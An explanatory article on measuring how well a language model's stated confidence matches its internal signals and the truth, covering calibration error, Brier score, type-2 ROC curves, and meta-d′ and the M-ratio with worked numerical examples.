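# Measuring the gap between what a language model internally registers and what it reports

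## What is compared: the truth, the internal signal and the report

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it generates that confidence as text too, and the stated confidence may not match what the rest of the network's computation indicates about the answer. A growing body of research measures this mismatch, using statistics from machine learning and from the psychology of confidence, where experimenters have long asked people to make a judgment and then rate how sure they were.

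In an invented example, a user asks a model in which year Norway left its union with Sweden. The model answers "1814" and, when asked for its confidence, writes "90%". The answer is wrong, because the union began in 1814 and ended in 1905. The probabilities from which the model drew its answer were 0.48 for 1814 and 0.41 for 1905, so it was only slightly more likely to give the wrong year than the right one. A small classifier that takes the network's intermediate computations as input puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.35. Researchers can record a real counterpart of each of these numbers. The example includes the truth (the answer is wrong), an internal signal (the answer is doubtful) and a report (the answer is 90% certain), and any two of these can differ.

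The internal signal can come from several places. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this probability exists by construction, whereas someone has to elicit or interpret the confidence in a model's words and behavior. The calculation is simpler for multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities of the letters A to D at the answer position, rescale them to sum to one, and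 use the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on the activations of a model whose weights are held fixed, to predict a label such as whether the answer is correct. Probe scores and token probabilities are internal signals because neither depends on what the model writes about itself. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes to describe its own certainty, such as "90%" or "I'm fairly sure".

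The model in the Norway case can be described as registering a doubt that it does not report. "Registering" here means only that some quantity in the network tends to take different values when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A thermostat registers temperature in the same sense, which does not imply that it is aware of the cold. Researchers who apply psychologists' tools to language models tend to limit their claims in a similar way. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the mapping from human observers to language models as "functional, not literal". *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tests only whether confidence ratings predict performance and makes no claim about whether the models have genuine self-monitoring.

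### Three comparisons

Comparing the internal signal with the truth tests whether the network carries any information about its own errors. If nothing in the activations or probabilities differs between right and wrong answers, the model has no such information to leave out of its report. The comparison requires hundreds of answers, because a score of 0.35 on a single wrong answer might be luck.

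Comparing the report with the truth shows how far a reader can rely on the stated confidence. This comparison matters most in use, since users and the programs that act on a model's output usually see only the text. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately in words. A model that writes "90%" after every answer may have no internal information about its uncertainty, or it may have that information and fail to express it. Checking the report against an answer key can't distinguish these two faults, which need different fixes.

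Comparing the report with the internal signal shows whether the model's words follow its computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, deliberately keep this question separate from correctness. They measure how well the model's stated numerical confidence agrees with its token probabilities, without treating those probabilities as the true uncertainty, since they are often inaccurate themselves. The comparison needs no answer key, although training a probe to read the internal signal may have needed one. It can therefore be used on questions whose answers nobody can check, the setting that makes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, so hard. However, the report and the internal signal can agree and both be wrong.

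In general, two of the comparisons are not enough to infer the third. Suppose that over many questions the internal signal and the report each correlate with correctness at 0.5. The correlation between the signal and the report could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. At 1, one is a rescaled version of the other. Near −0.5, they catch different errors, and a user who had both could judge which answers are correct much better than a user who had only one.

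The measured values are at the low end of that range. Zhang and colleagues had 30 open models answer classification questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen answer had an average correlation of 0.135. The correlation was somewhat higher in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow users' requests, than in the base models they came from (0.172 against 0.118, just short of the usual threshold for significance). But the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was further from their actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.287 against 0.191. Someone who looked only at the agreement between report and internal signal would conclude that instruction tuning had, if anything, helped.

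Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, find an even weaker link between raw stated confidence and the output of a probe, with a rank correlation of 0.086 in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The probes predict whether the model's repeated answers to a question will agree, not whether an answer is right. When the researchers rescaled the signals separately for each combination of model and task, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83, but they attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Both signals are lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the two signals have little to do with each other on any given question.

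Similar evidence comes from activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* trained one probe to predict Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence.

The two probes explained up to 55% and 85% of the variance on held-out questions. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their directions in activation space were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. This fits the weak correlations, although predictions from perpendicular directions can still be related, since activations can vary along both directions together.

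### Type-1 and type-2 tasks

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, follow the convention in psychology of calling an original judgment the type-1 task and the judgment of whether it was correct the type-2 task. In their experiments, the type-1 task is to say which of two stimuli appeared. For a language model, it is to answer the question. Servajean and Servajean, for instance, have GPT-5 and two other models decide whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, then rate from 1 to 5 how likely the decision is to be correct.

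In this view, the type-2 task is a second discrimination, made about the answer to the first. The target is a correct answer, and high confidence counts as reporting that the target was detected. High confidence is a type-2 hit if the answer is correct and a type-2 false alarm if it is wrong. Low confidence is a type-2 miss if the answer is correct and a type-2 correct rejection if it is wrong.

An internal signal can relate to either task. In the Norway example, the classifier assesses the model's own answer, so its score of 0.35 belongs to the type-2 task. The weight of 0.41 on 1905 relates to the type-1 task. It shows that the right answer was a close second, which the model's reply did not indicate.

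### Calibration, and a model that has it for free

The most common way to score confidence is to ask whether the numbers mean what they say. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, and for each bin b they compare the share of correct answers, acc(b), with the mean confidence, conf(b). They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, n(b):

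ECE = Σ over bins b of (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero, the best possible score. All its answers fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8. But the reported confidence can't help a user find the wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case, in which calibration is perfect and the ranking of answers is no better than chance.

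The model lacks metacognitive sensitivity, meaning its confidence does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Servajean and Servajean imagine a participant with the opposite problem, who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. This participant has perfect sensitivity, because anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out all the errors, but very poor calibration. If the participant is also right 80% of the time, the ECE is 0.198, all of it from the wrong answers.

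One might hope that a better score would fix this. The usual candidate is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, recall that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

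The outcome variance depends only on how often the answers are right. The calibration error uses the same gaps as the ECE, but squared. Resolution is the spread in accuracy between the confidence levels, and it improves the score when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model that always says 80% scores 0.16 + 0 − 0 = 0.16, and the participant who says 100% and 99% scores 0.16 + 0.196 − 0.16 = 0.196. So the Brier score still ranks the uninformative model first, even though it takes sensitivity into account. Because it combines calibration and resolution into a single total, it doesn't show which of the two is missing.

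Something close to the degenerate case occurs in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compare signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among repeated samples, which estimates the model's output probabilities by asking the same question ten times, had an ECE of 0.070, about twice as bad. The order reverses on resolution, where higher is better: agreement scored 0.064 and stated confidence 0.032. This is because the stated confidence, after the researchers rescaled it, stayed near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.5. The ECE also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. For the probe on the same 842 questions, it was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

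Calibration still matters. Someone who reads "90%" and has no record of the model's past answers can only take the number at face value, and calibration measures how safe that is. Terranova and colleagues tested calibration on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement among repeated samples, hedging phrases such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. They converted the hedging phrases to probabilities with the help of native speakers' ratings. Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the release documents of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

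### Building the type-2 ROC curve

To measure sensitivity on its own, psychologists use a curve from signal detection theory, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC. Its type-2 version takes only a table of counts. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and rates its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. It gets 140 right and 60 wrong, and the ratings fall like this:

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
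|---|---|---|
| High | 84 | 12 |
| Medium | 42 | 24 |
| Low | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 140 | 60 |

The strictest rule for trusting the model accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is high. This rule accepts 84 of the 140 correct answers, so the type-2 hit rate is 84/140 = 0.6. It also accepts 12 of the 60 wrong answers, so the type-2 false-alarm rate is 12/60 = 0.2. On a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, the rule gives the point (0.2, 0.6).

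If the rule also accepts medium confidence, the hit rate rises to (84 + 42)/140 = 0.9 and the false-alarm rate to (12 + 24)/60 = 0.6, which gives the point (0.6, 0.9). A rule that accepts everything gives (1, 1), and a rule that accepts nothing gives (0, 0). Straight lines joining the four points form the type-2 ROC curve. A confidence scale from 0 to 100 works the same way, with more cutoffs and more points.

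The area under the curve is the summary number, AUROC2. Here it consists of three strips, one between each pair of neighboring points:

- from 0 to 0.2, an area of 0.2 × (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.06
- from 0.2 to 0.6, an area of 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.30
- from 0.6 to 1, an area of 0.4 × (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.38

They add up to an area of 0.74. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain the area as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The area is the fraction of these bets that win, counting a tie as half a win. The table gives 140 × 60 = 8,400 possible pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 5,040 of them and the same rating in 2,352, which confirms the area, since (5,040 + 1,176)/8,400 = 0.74.

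A model that says 80% every time produces only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line between them is the diagonal, so the area under it is 0.5, the value for pure chance. The curve for the participant who says 100% when right and 99% when wrong reaches the top left corner, so its area is 1. The area therefore correctly ranks the participant above the model, whereas the ECE ranked them in the opposite order.

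The curve works with any number attached to each answer, not only a confidence rating. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence*, build it from people's response times, treating fast answers as confident ones, and find that speed holds about two-thirds as much information about correctness as the ratings do. Because the method accepts any such number, researchers can draw one curve from a language model's stated confidence and another from a probe's score, using the same answers and answer key, and compare the two areas on a common scale.

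The results vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with areas between 0.6 and 0.8 on items where the area for stated confidence is close to 0.5. As in the Norway example, the activations contain information that the model's stated confidence does not reflect. But probes do not always outperform simpler measures. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations predicted correctness with an area of only 0.59, while a confidence score from the model's output probabilities reached 0.62. Sarfati and colleagues, working with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events, found almost the same sensitivity for the probe and for stated confidence, with areas of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Many of the stated numbers were too high, and forecasts that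 the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time.

### What the area leaves out and what it lets in

The forecasting result shows that the type-2 ROC curve ignores overall overconfidence and underconfidence, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If we replace high, medium and low in the 200 answers with 99%, 98% and 97%, the area under the curve is still 0.74, but the ECE is 0.28 because the model reports near certainty while getting 30% of its answers wrong. If we instead use 87.5%, 64% and 37%, which are roughly the shares of correct answers at each level, the area stays the same and the ECE drops almost to zero. This makes the area useful for measuring what information a signal carries, since a badly labeled scale is easier to fix than missing information, but it is a serious limitation for someone who has to act on a single "99%".

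The obvious remedy is to report both calibration and sensitivity, but comparisons between models still need care. Cacioli gives an example in which the two measures rank a pair of models differently. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a lower ECE than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), while Mistral has the higher sensitivity on a measure that fits bell curves to the evidence (1.97 against 1.39). But the areas under the curve for the same data are 0.773 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, which would make Llama better on both calibration and sensitivity. Cacioli also warns that the fitted values for Mistral change a lot with the choice of bins, and a different binning lowers them to about 1.5. Calibration and sensitivity are still distinct, but this example illustrates the difference less well than it first appears to.

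The area also does not remove the influence of accuracy on the type-1 task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses blindly between two options and gets half of the answers right by luck. No confidence rating, however careful, could separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, because nothing distinguishes them at the time. The area must therefore be near 0.5, but this doesn't show that the person is bad at judging their own answers. As the questions get easier for the answerer, the evidence behind each answer gets stronger, and the same skill at rating confidence produces a larger area.

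The effect is large enough to matter for language models. Across the models and tasks that Servajean and Servajean tested, the area under the type-2 curve had a rank correlation of 0.9 with sensitivity on the type-1 task. So if one model has an area of 0.80 and another 0.70, the first may make better use of its evidence when it rates its confidence, or it may just be better at answering the questions. Psychologists developed meta-d′ to separate these explanations. It measures how strong the evidence behind the answers would have to be for an ideal observer to produce the same confidence ratings.

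## Meta-d′ and the M-ratio: removing the effect of accuracy

Meta-d′ relies on an ideal observer from signal detection theory, which models choices between two options based on noisy evidence. For example, a language model might sort equal numbers of negative and positive sentences. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single number x, the evidence, which tends to be low for negative sentences and high for positive ones. Within each category, x follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and the two curves overlap. In Maniscalco and Lau's convention, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between their means is d′, the sensitivity on the type-1 task. The convention also has the curves cross at zero, so the means are −d′/2 for negative sentences and +d′/2 for positive ones. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the model can only guess.

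The model answers "positive" if x is above a cutoff called the criterion, c. An unbiased model has a criterion of zero. The higher the criterion, the less often the model answers "positive".

Researchers can work out both quantities from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. (These are type-1 rates.) The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.159) = −1. Then:

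d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose the model labels 84.1% of the positive sentences and 15.9% of the negative ones as positive. Its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, its criterion is 0, and it is right 84.1% of the time. If its criterion rose to 1, it would label 50% of the positive sentences and 2.3% of the negative ones as positive. Its accuracy would fall to 73.9%, but d′ would still be 2, because the evidence separates the two categories as well as before. This is why psychologists prefer d′ to accuracy.

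### What an ideal observer's confidence looks like

An ideal observer in this theory bases its confidence on the same x that it used to answer. The further x is from the criterion c, the more likely the answer is to be right. To rate its confidence as high or low, the observer needs two more cutoffs, one on each side of c. If they are at −1 and 1, confidence is high when x is below −1 or above 1, and low in between.

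The type-2 rates then follow from the areas under the curves. Consider only the "positive" answers. They are correct when the sentence is positive, so the correct answers are the part of the positive curve above c, and the wrong ones are the part of the negative curve above c. Write Φ(a) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and c₂ for the confidence cutoff. For these answers:

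type-2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type-2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(c₂ + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

With d′ = 2, c = 0 and c₂ = 1, half of the positive curve lies above 1 and 84.1% lies above 0, so the observer is highly confident in 0.5/0.8413 = 59.4% of its correct "positive" answers. The negative curve has 2.3% of its area above 1 and 15.9% above 0, so the observer is highly confident in 14.3% of its wrong "positive" answers. The "negative" answers are a mirror image, so the same two rates hold for all answers.

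Once d′ and c are known, c₂ is the only free parameter in these formulas, and moving it outwards from the criterion traces the observer's whole type-2 ROC curve. With no response bias, the area under this curve (AUROC2) is about 0.66 for an observer with d′ = 1 and about 0.80 for one with d′ = 2. Both observers make perfect use of their evidence when they rate their confidence, so the difference comes entirely from the type-1 task.

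Response bias also changes the area. In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) computed the best type-2 curve that an observer could reach at different criteria, and found that the area is largest when the observer gives the same answer almost every time. If a model answers "positive" to every sentence, it is correct only on the positive ones, so judging whether an answer is right becomes the same task as telling positive sentences from negative ones. At d′ = 1, increasing the bias therefore raises the area from 0.66 towards 0.76, the area under the type-1 ROC curve.

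The formula for d′ doesn't work for type-2 hit and false-alarm rates, because it assumes two bell curves, and the evidence behind correct and wrong answers consists of bell curves cut off at the criterion. Barrett and colleagues kept the type-1 d′ of an ideal observer at 1 and varied only the observer's cutoffs. Within a range that real experiments could produce, the "type-2 d′" calculated this way went from 0.40 to 0.95. When the criterion was unbiased, type-2 d′ was highest for an observer who was hardly ever confident.

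### Working backwards to meta-d′

Meta-d′ is the d′ implied by an observed pair of type-2 rates. It comes from applying the same formulas in reverse, since each d′ implies one type-2 curve for a given bias.

Suppose the sentence-sorting model, with its d′ of 2 and no bias, gives high confidence to 44.6% of its correct answers and 21.7% of its wrong ones. Both figures are worse than the ideal 59.4% and 14.3%, but the ideal figures assume a cutoff of 1, and the model may be using a different one. An ideal observer with d′ = 2 would need a cutoff of 0.82 to give high confidence to 21.7% of its wrong answers. It would then give high confidence to about 68% of its correct answers, compared with the model's 44.6%, so no choice of cutoff can explain the difference.

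To find the value of d′ that does fit, one can try several and ask which cutoff each of the two observed rates would require:

| Trial value of d′ | Cutoff that gives 44.6% of correct answers | Cutoff that gives 21.7% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 1.32 | 0.82 |

An observer has only one cutoff on each side, so the two columns must agree, and they do at d′ = 1. As a check, a d′ of 1 and a cutoff of 1 give a type-2 hit rate of 0.309/0.691 = 0.446 and a type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.067/0.309 = 0.217. The model's meta-d′ is therefore 1, and dividing it by the model's d′ of 2 gives an M-ratio of 0.5.

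Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency and interpret a value of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating. By this interpretation, the sentence-sorting model loses half of the evidence. That percentage applies to d′ and does not carry over to other scales. An ideal observer's AUROC2 is 0.80 at d′ = 2 and 0.66 at d′ = 1, so on that measure the model keeps just over half of the ideal observer's margin above chance.

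Meta-d′ shows how informative a model's confidence ratings are, but the M-ratio is the relevant measure of a gap between what the model internally registers and what it reports. Imagine a second model with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1. Its ratings are as informative as the first model's, because they separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The M-ratios differ because the first model's ratings leave out some of the evidence available to it, while the second model's leave out none.

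Meta-d′ doesn't identify the cause of the shortfall. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials by an observer with d′ = 2 whose confidence came from a noisier copy of the evidence. The added noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise in the evidence, and the fitted meta-d′ was 1.07. Noise of this kind would account for a ratio near 0.5, but so might confidence cutoffs that shift between trials, and Fleming and Lau note that meta-d′ cannot distinguish the two. The ratio is also defined relative to the theory's model of the type-1 task, so it doesn't measure evidence inside the network that was not used in the answers.

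### Estimating it from counts

The data for a fit are counts of each confidence rating, split by the true category and the answer. With 1,000 sentences, the worked case looks roughly like this:

| True category | "Negative", high | "Negative", low | "Positive", low | "Positive", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 188 | 233 | 62 | 17 |
| Positive | 17 | 62 | 233 | 188 |

In the worked case, one value of d′ fits both kinds of answer exactly because they mirror each other. An exact fit is rare with real data. A scale with k levels has k − 1 confidence cutoffs on each side of the criterion, so there are 2(k − 1) + 1 unknowns including meta-d′. But the ratings give 4(k − 1) independent proportions, and usually no single set of values matches them all.

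The standard solution is maximum likelihood. For any trial values of meta-d′ and the cutoffs, the formulas give the probability P of each rating y for each true category s and answer r. The likelihood of the data is proportional to the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of its count n:

L ∝ Π over y, s and r of P(y | s, r)^n(y, s, r)

A computer searches for the values that maximize L while keeping the cutoffs in their proper order. The search uses the actual answers only to define the groups. The answers determine d′, and the ratings determine meta-d′.

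Maniscalco and Lau fit separate curves to the "positive" and "negative" answers, with a common meta-d′, because a single curve for all answers would make uneven confidence cutoffs look like poor sensitivity. In their example, an observer has d′ = 2 and an unbiased criterion. With confidence cutoffs at −1 and 1, its overall type-2 hit rate is 0.59 and its false-alarm rate is 0.14. With cutoffs at −1.5 and 0.76, the false-alarm rate is still 0.14 but the hit rate drops to 0.54. The evidence is as good as before and the ratings for each type of answer follow the same curve, but the observer now needs stronger evidence to be confident in one answer than in the other.

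The fit also has to place a criterion on the imaginary observer's evidence axis, which sets the observer's response bias. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, at its observed value. If an observer has d′ = 3 and c = 1, then c′ is 1/3, and a fit that tries d′ = 1 places the criterion at 1/3. Keeping the criterion at 1 would put it beyond the mean of the upper curve, which is now 0.5, and would turn a mild bias into a strong one.

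Empty cells in the table cause problems because they can produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which corresponds to an infinite z. A model that is seldom wrong, for example, may have no high-confidence errors. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every cell. The simulations in *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) used 0.25. This is harmless with hundreds of errors, but 20 answers at 84% accuracy would include only about three, spread over four cells on a two-level confidence scale. Adding 0.25 to each of those cells would add one artificial error in total, about a quarter of the error data.

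Excluding people with extreme rates can bias estimates of meta-d′. Barrett and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with 50 trials each, at three levels of metacognition. When they excluded only people with rates of exactly 0 or 1 (or a hit rate no higher than the false-alarm rate), the estimates were somewhat too high. When they excluded everyone with a rate below 0.05 or above 0.95, the estimates were too low, by a larger amount. In another simulation with 300 trials per person, the bias was roughly zero under either rule.

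Fleming offers a hierarchical Bayesian method for studies with many participants and few trials each. It estimates the individuals and the group together, rather than fitting each person alone and averaging the results, and it assumes that the logarithms of people's M-ratios follow a normal distribution across the group. A person with little data has little influence on the group estimate, and the method pulls that person's estimate toward the group average, which makes extreme values less likely. The method uses the raw counts, even when some are zero, so it needs no padding. It also gives a range of plausible values for the group's M-ratio.

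To compare the methods, Fleming simulated groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio and between 20 and 400 trials each, and tested whether each method wrongly rejected the true value. Maximum likelihood did so unacceptably often with fewer than about 200 trials per person, while the hierarchical method kept the error rate acceptable down to about 50. However, Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that the hierarchical method's estimate for each person depends on the average of the group included in the fit, so individual estimates are not comparable between studies fitted separately.

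### Ratios above 1

An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1, but the ratio can exceed 1 when confidence draws on more than the evidence behind the answer. Fleming lists ways this can happen, such as further processing of the stimulus after the answer, or knowledge of other things that affect performance. For example, a person who answers in a hurry and then notices the slip will give the wrong answer a low rating, for a reason that played no part in choosing it. Barrett and colleagues modeled this case by letting evidence build up between the answer and the rating. Meta-d′ was above d′ wherever they placed the cutoffs, as it should be. When they let the evidence decay instead, meta-d′ was below d′.

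A ratio above 1 can also arise without extra information if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose an observer can only guess on half of a test's questions (d′ = 0) and finds the other half easy (d′ = 4). The observer is unbiased and is highly confident whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from the criterion. It answers 73.9% of the questions correctly, which gives a d′ of 1.28. It has high confidence in 67.7% of its correct answers and 30.6% of its wrong ones, which fits a meta-d′ of 1.60. The M-ratio is therefore 1.25, although every rating used the same evidence as the answer. The ratio exceeds 1 because strong evidence mostly comes from easy questions, where the answers are nearly always right, while the pooled d′ is calculated as if all the questions were equally hard.

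Finally, the estimate can be above 1 by chance. Guggenmos calculated M-ratios for participants in the Confidence Database, a public collection of 145 studies in which people made judgments and rated their confidence. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 4% had a ratio above 1.5 and 2.4% had a negative one. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these figures were 10% and 4%.

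These possibilities make a ratio of 1 a less useful dividing line than the theory suggests. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) advises against automatically reading a ratio below 1 as a loss of signal, or one above 1 as a gain. In the sentence-sorting case, a mixture of easy and hard sentences would push the ratio up, which could hide part of the loss.

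### Whether the ratio is independent of accuracy and bias

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is meant to give a number that doesn't depend on how good someone is at the type-1 task. In theory this works for an ideal observer, whose ratio is always 1. It may not work for anyone else, because their ratio depends on what kind of noise corrupts their ratings.

Guggenmos first tested this by simulating observers whose confidence reports contained a fixed amount of random noise. At intermediate noise levels, their M-ratio was close to zero near chance performance, rose steeply as the task became easier, and declined slowly once d′ passed about 2. The difference meta-d′ − d′, which some researchers use instead of the ratio, did much worse and declined throughout. For example, an observer who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of zero on any task. The ratio is then also zero, as it should be,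 but the difference equals −d′ and becomes more negative as the observer's answers become more accurate.

To test this on real people, Guggenmos used the 1,757 participants in the Confidence Database who had done at least 400 trials of a two-choice task with a d′ above 0.5. The M-ratio divides by d′, so an overestimate of d′ makes the ratio too low, and such errors would create a false correlation between the two. To avoid this, Guggenmos split each person's trials into two interleaved halves and took d′ from one half and the ratio from the other. The M-ratio still fell as d′ rose, with a slope of −0.08 and a standard error of 0.03. The slope for the difference between meta-d′ and d′ was −0.17. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed its trend within studies, although a weak negative correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled all participants. With the hierarchical method, the slope was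 −0.19, steeper than for the plain ratio.

So the ratio does depend on accuracy, but the effect is small compared with the typical M-ratio in these data, about 0.8. Guggenmos acknowledges that part of the effect could be real. For example, people might have less attention left for judging their answers when they put more into getting them right, and a correction should not remove a trend with that cause.

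Rahnev tested whether any other measure does better by comparing 17 measures on six large datasets from the same database. They included AUROC2, meta-d′, simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, and versions of these with the value expected of an ideal observer divided out or subtracted. Two came from explicit models of how noise gets into confidence. One of these, meta-noise, estimates how much the confidence cutoffs vary from trial to trial.

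Three of the datasets had easy and hard conditions, with 20, 466 and 484 participants. Rahnev measured the change in each score between conditions in standard deviations (Cohen's d). From the hardest condition to the easiest, AUROC2 rose by 2.29 and meta-d′ by 2.47. The M-ratio fell by 0.18, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects, in agreement with Guggenmos. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrected more, giving a score that fell by 0.58. Meta-noise changed by 0.29 in the same direction as the M-ratio.

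To test the effect of a general tendency towards high or low confidence, Rahnev took the same ratings and merged either the two lowest levels or the two highest. Merging the lowest levels gives lower average ratings on the shortened scale, and merging the highest gives higher ones. In the high-confidence version, the M-ratio was 0.27 standard deviations higher and AUROC2 was 0.51 standard deviations higher. AUROC2 is unaffected by overconfidence only when the overconfidence relabels the scale and keeps every distinction between ratings. A person who gives most answers the top rating loses distinctions, and the score depends on which ones they lose.

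Response bias seemed to have little effect on the 17 measures. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.04 to 0.21, but these come from a single dataset of ten people who rated their confidence on a two-level scale, so a moderate effect is still possible.

The M-ratio is also noisy. Guggenmos correlated the ratios from the two halves of each person's trials and found correlations of 0.6 or less when each half had fewer than 400 trials. They rose to around 0.7 for 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 for 600 to 800. In the simulations, 250 trials at 60% accuracy gave a correlation of only 0.2. Low accuracy makes the ratio noisier because the ratio divides by d′, which is small when accuracy is low. If d′ is 0.4 and meta-d′ is 0.3, an error of 0.2 in d′ moves the ratio from 0.75 to either 0.5 or 1.5. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and about 80% accuracy.

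Rahnev observes that comparing halves of the same data measures split-half reliability, though Guggenmos calls it test–retest reliability. Rahnev's own split-half correlations are much higher, averaging 0.86 across the measures for halves of 100 trials. This is probably because Rahnev chose three large datasets and kept each level of difficulty separate, while Guggenmos included studies that mixed different conditions. A researcher with a varied set of questions should expect reliability closer to Guggenmos's figures.

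The M-ratio was far less stable when Rahnev compared different days, using 70 people who had each done 3,000 trials over six days. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its reliability was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for d′ with 400. AUROC2 and meta-d′ were more reliable than the M-ratio, but that may be only because they also reflect d′. These results are a reason for caution about treating the ratio as a fixed trait of a person. They apply less directly to a language model, which can answer thousands of questions and, if its weights are fixed, does not change from day to day.

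Rahnev concludes that no measure clearly outperforms the M-ratio. Meta-noise and two of the new ratios did about as well, and every other measure was worse on at least one important test. The M-ratio therefore remains a good default, and Rahnev suggests using a model-based measure to check results that might depend on performance or confidence bias. Rahnev expects the model-based measures to replace the M-ratio eventually, because their assumptions about where the noise comes from are explicit. However, all six datasets come from perception experiments, such as judging which of two squares contains more dots.

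### The assumption of equal variances

So far we have assumed that the two bell curves have the same width. This is plausible when the two categories are alike, as with a pattern tilted left or right, but more doubtful when the task is to detect something. If a faint signal varies in strength, the evidence will spread more widely on trials with a signal than on trials without one.

Unequal widths can look like a difference in metacognition between "yes" and "no" answers. If the "signal" curve is wider, evidence far above the criterion almost always comes from a signal, so high confidence in a "yes" is very informative. Evidence far below the criterion can come from either curve, so high confidence in a "no" is much less informative. A fit that assumes equal widths will therefore give a high estimate of metacognition for "yes" and a low one for "no". Maniscalco and Lau generated data from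 a model with unequal widths and fitted it well with an equal-width model that had a separate meta-d′ for each answer. The reverse also worked, so confidence ratings alone could not show which model had produced the data.

Barrett and colleagues found that meta-d′ varied more with the placement of the cutoffs when one curve was twice as wide as the other. But in almost all cases, it was still below d′ when they had degraded the evidence for confidence and above d′ when they had improved it. So the direction of a gap between meta-d′ and d′ seems more reliable than its exact size. Fleming recommends keeping the equal-width model unless a researcher has independent estimates of the two widths. Rahnev computed all the ratios assuming equal widths, and notes that unequal widths might change the results.

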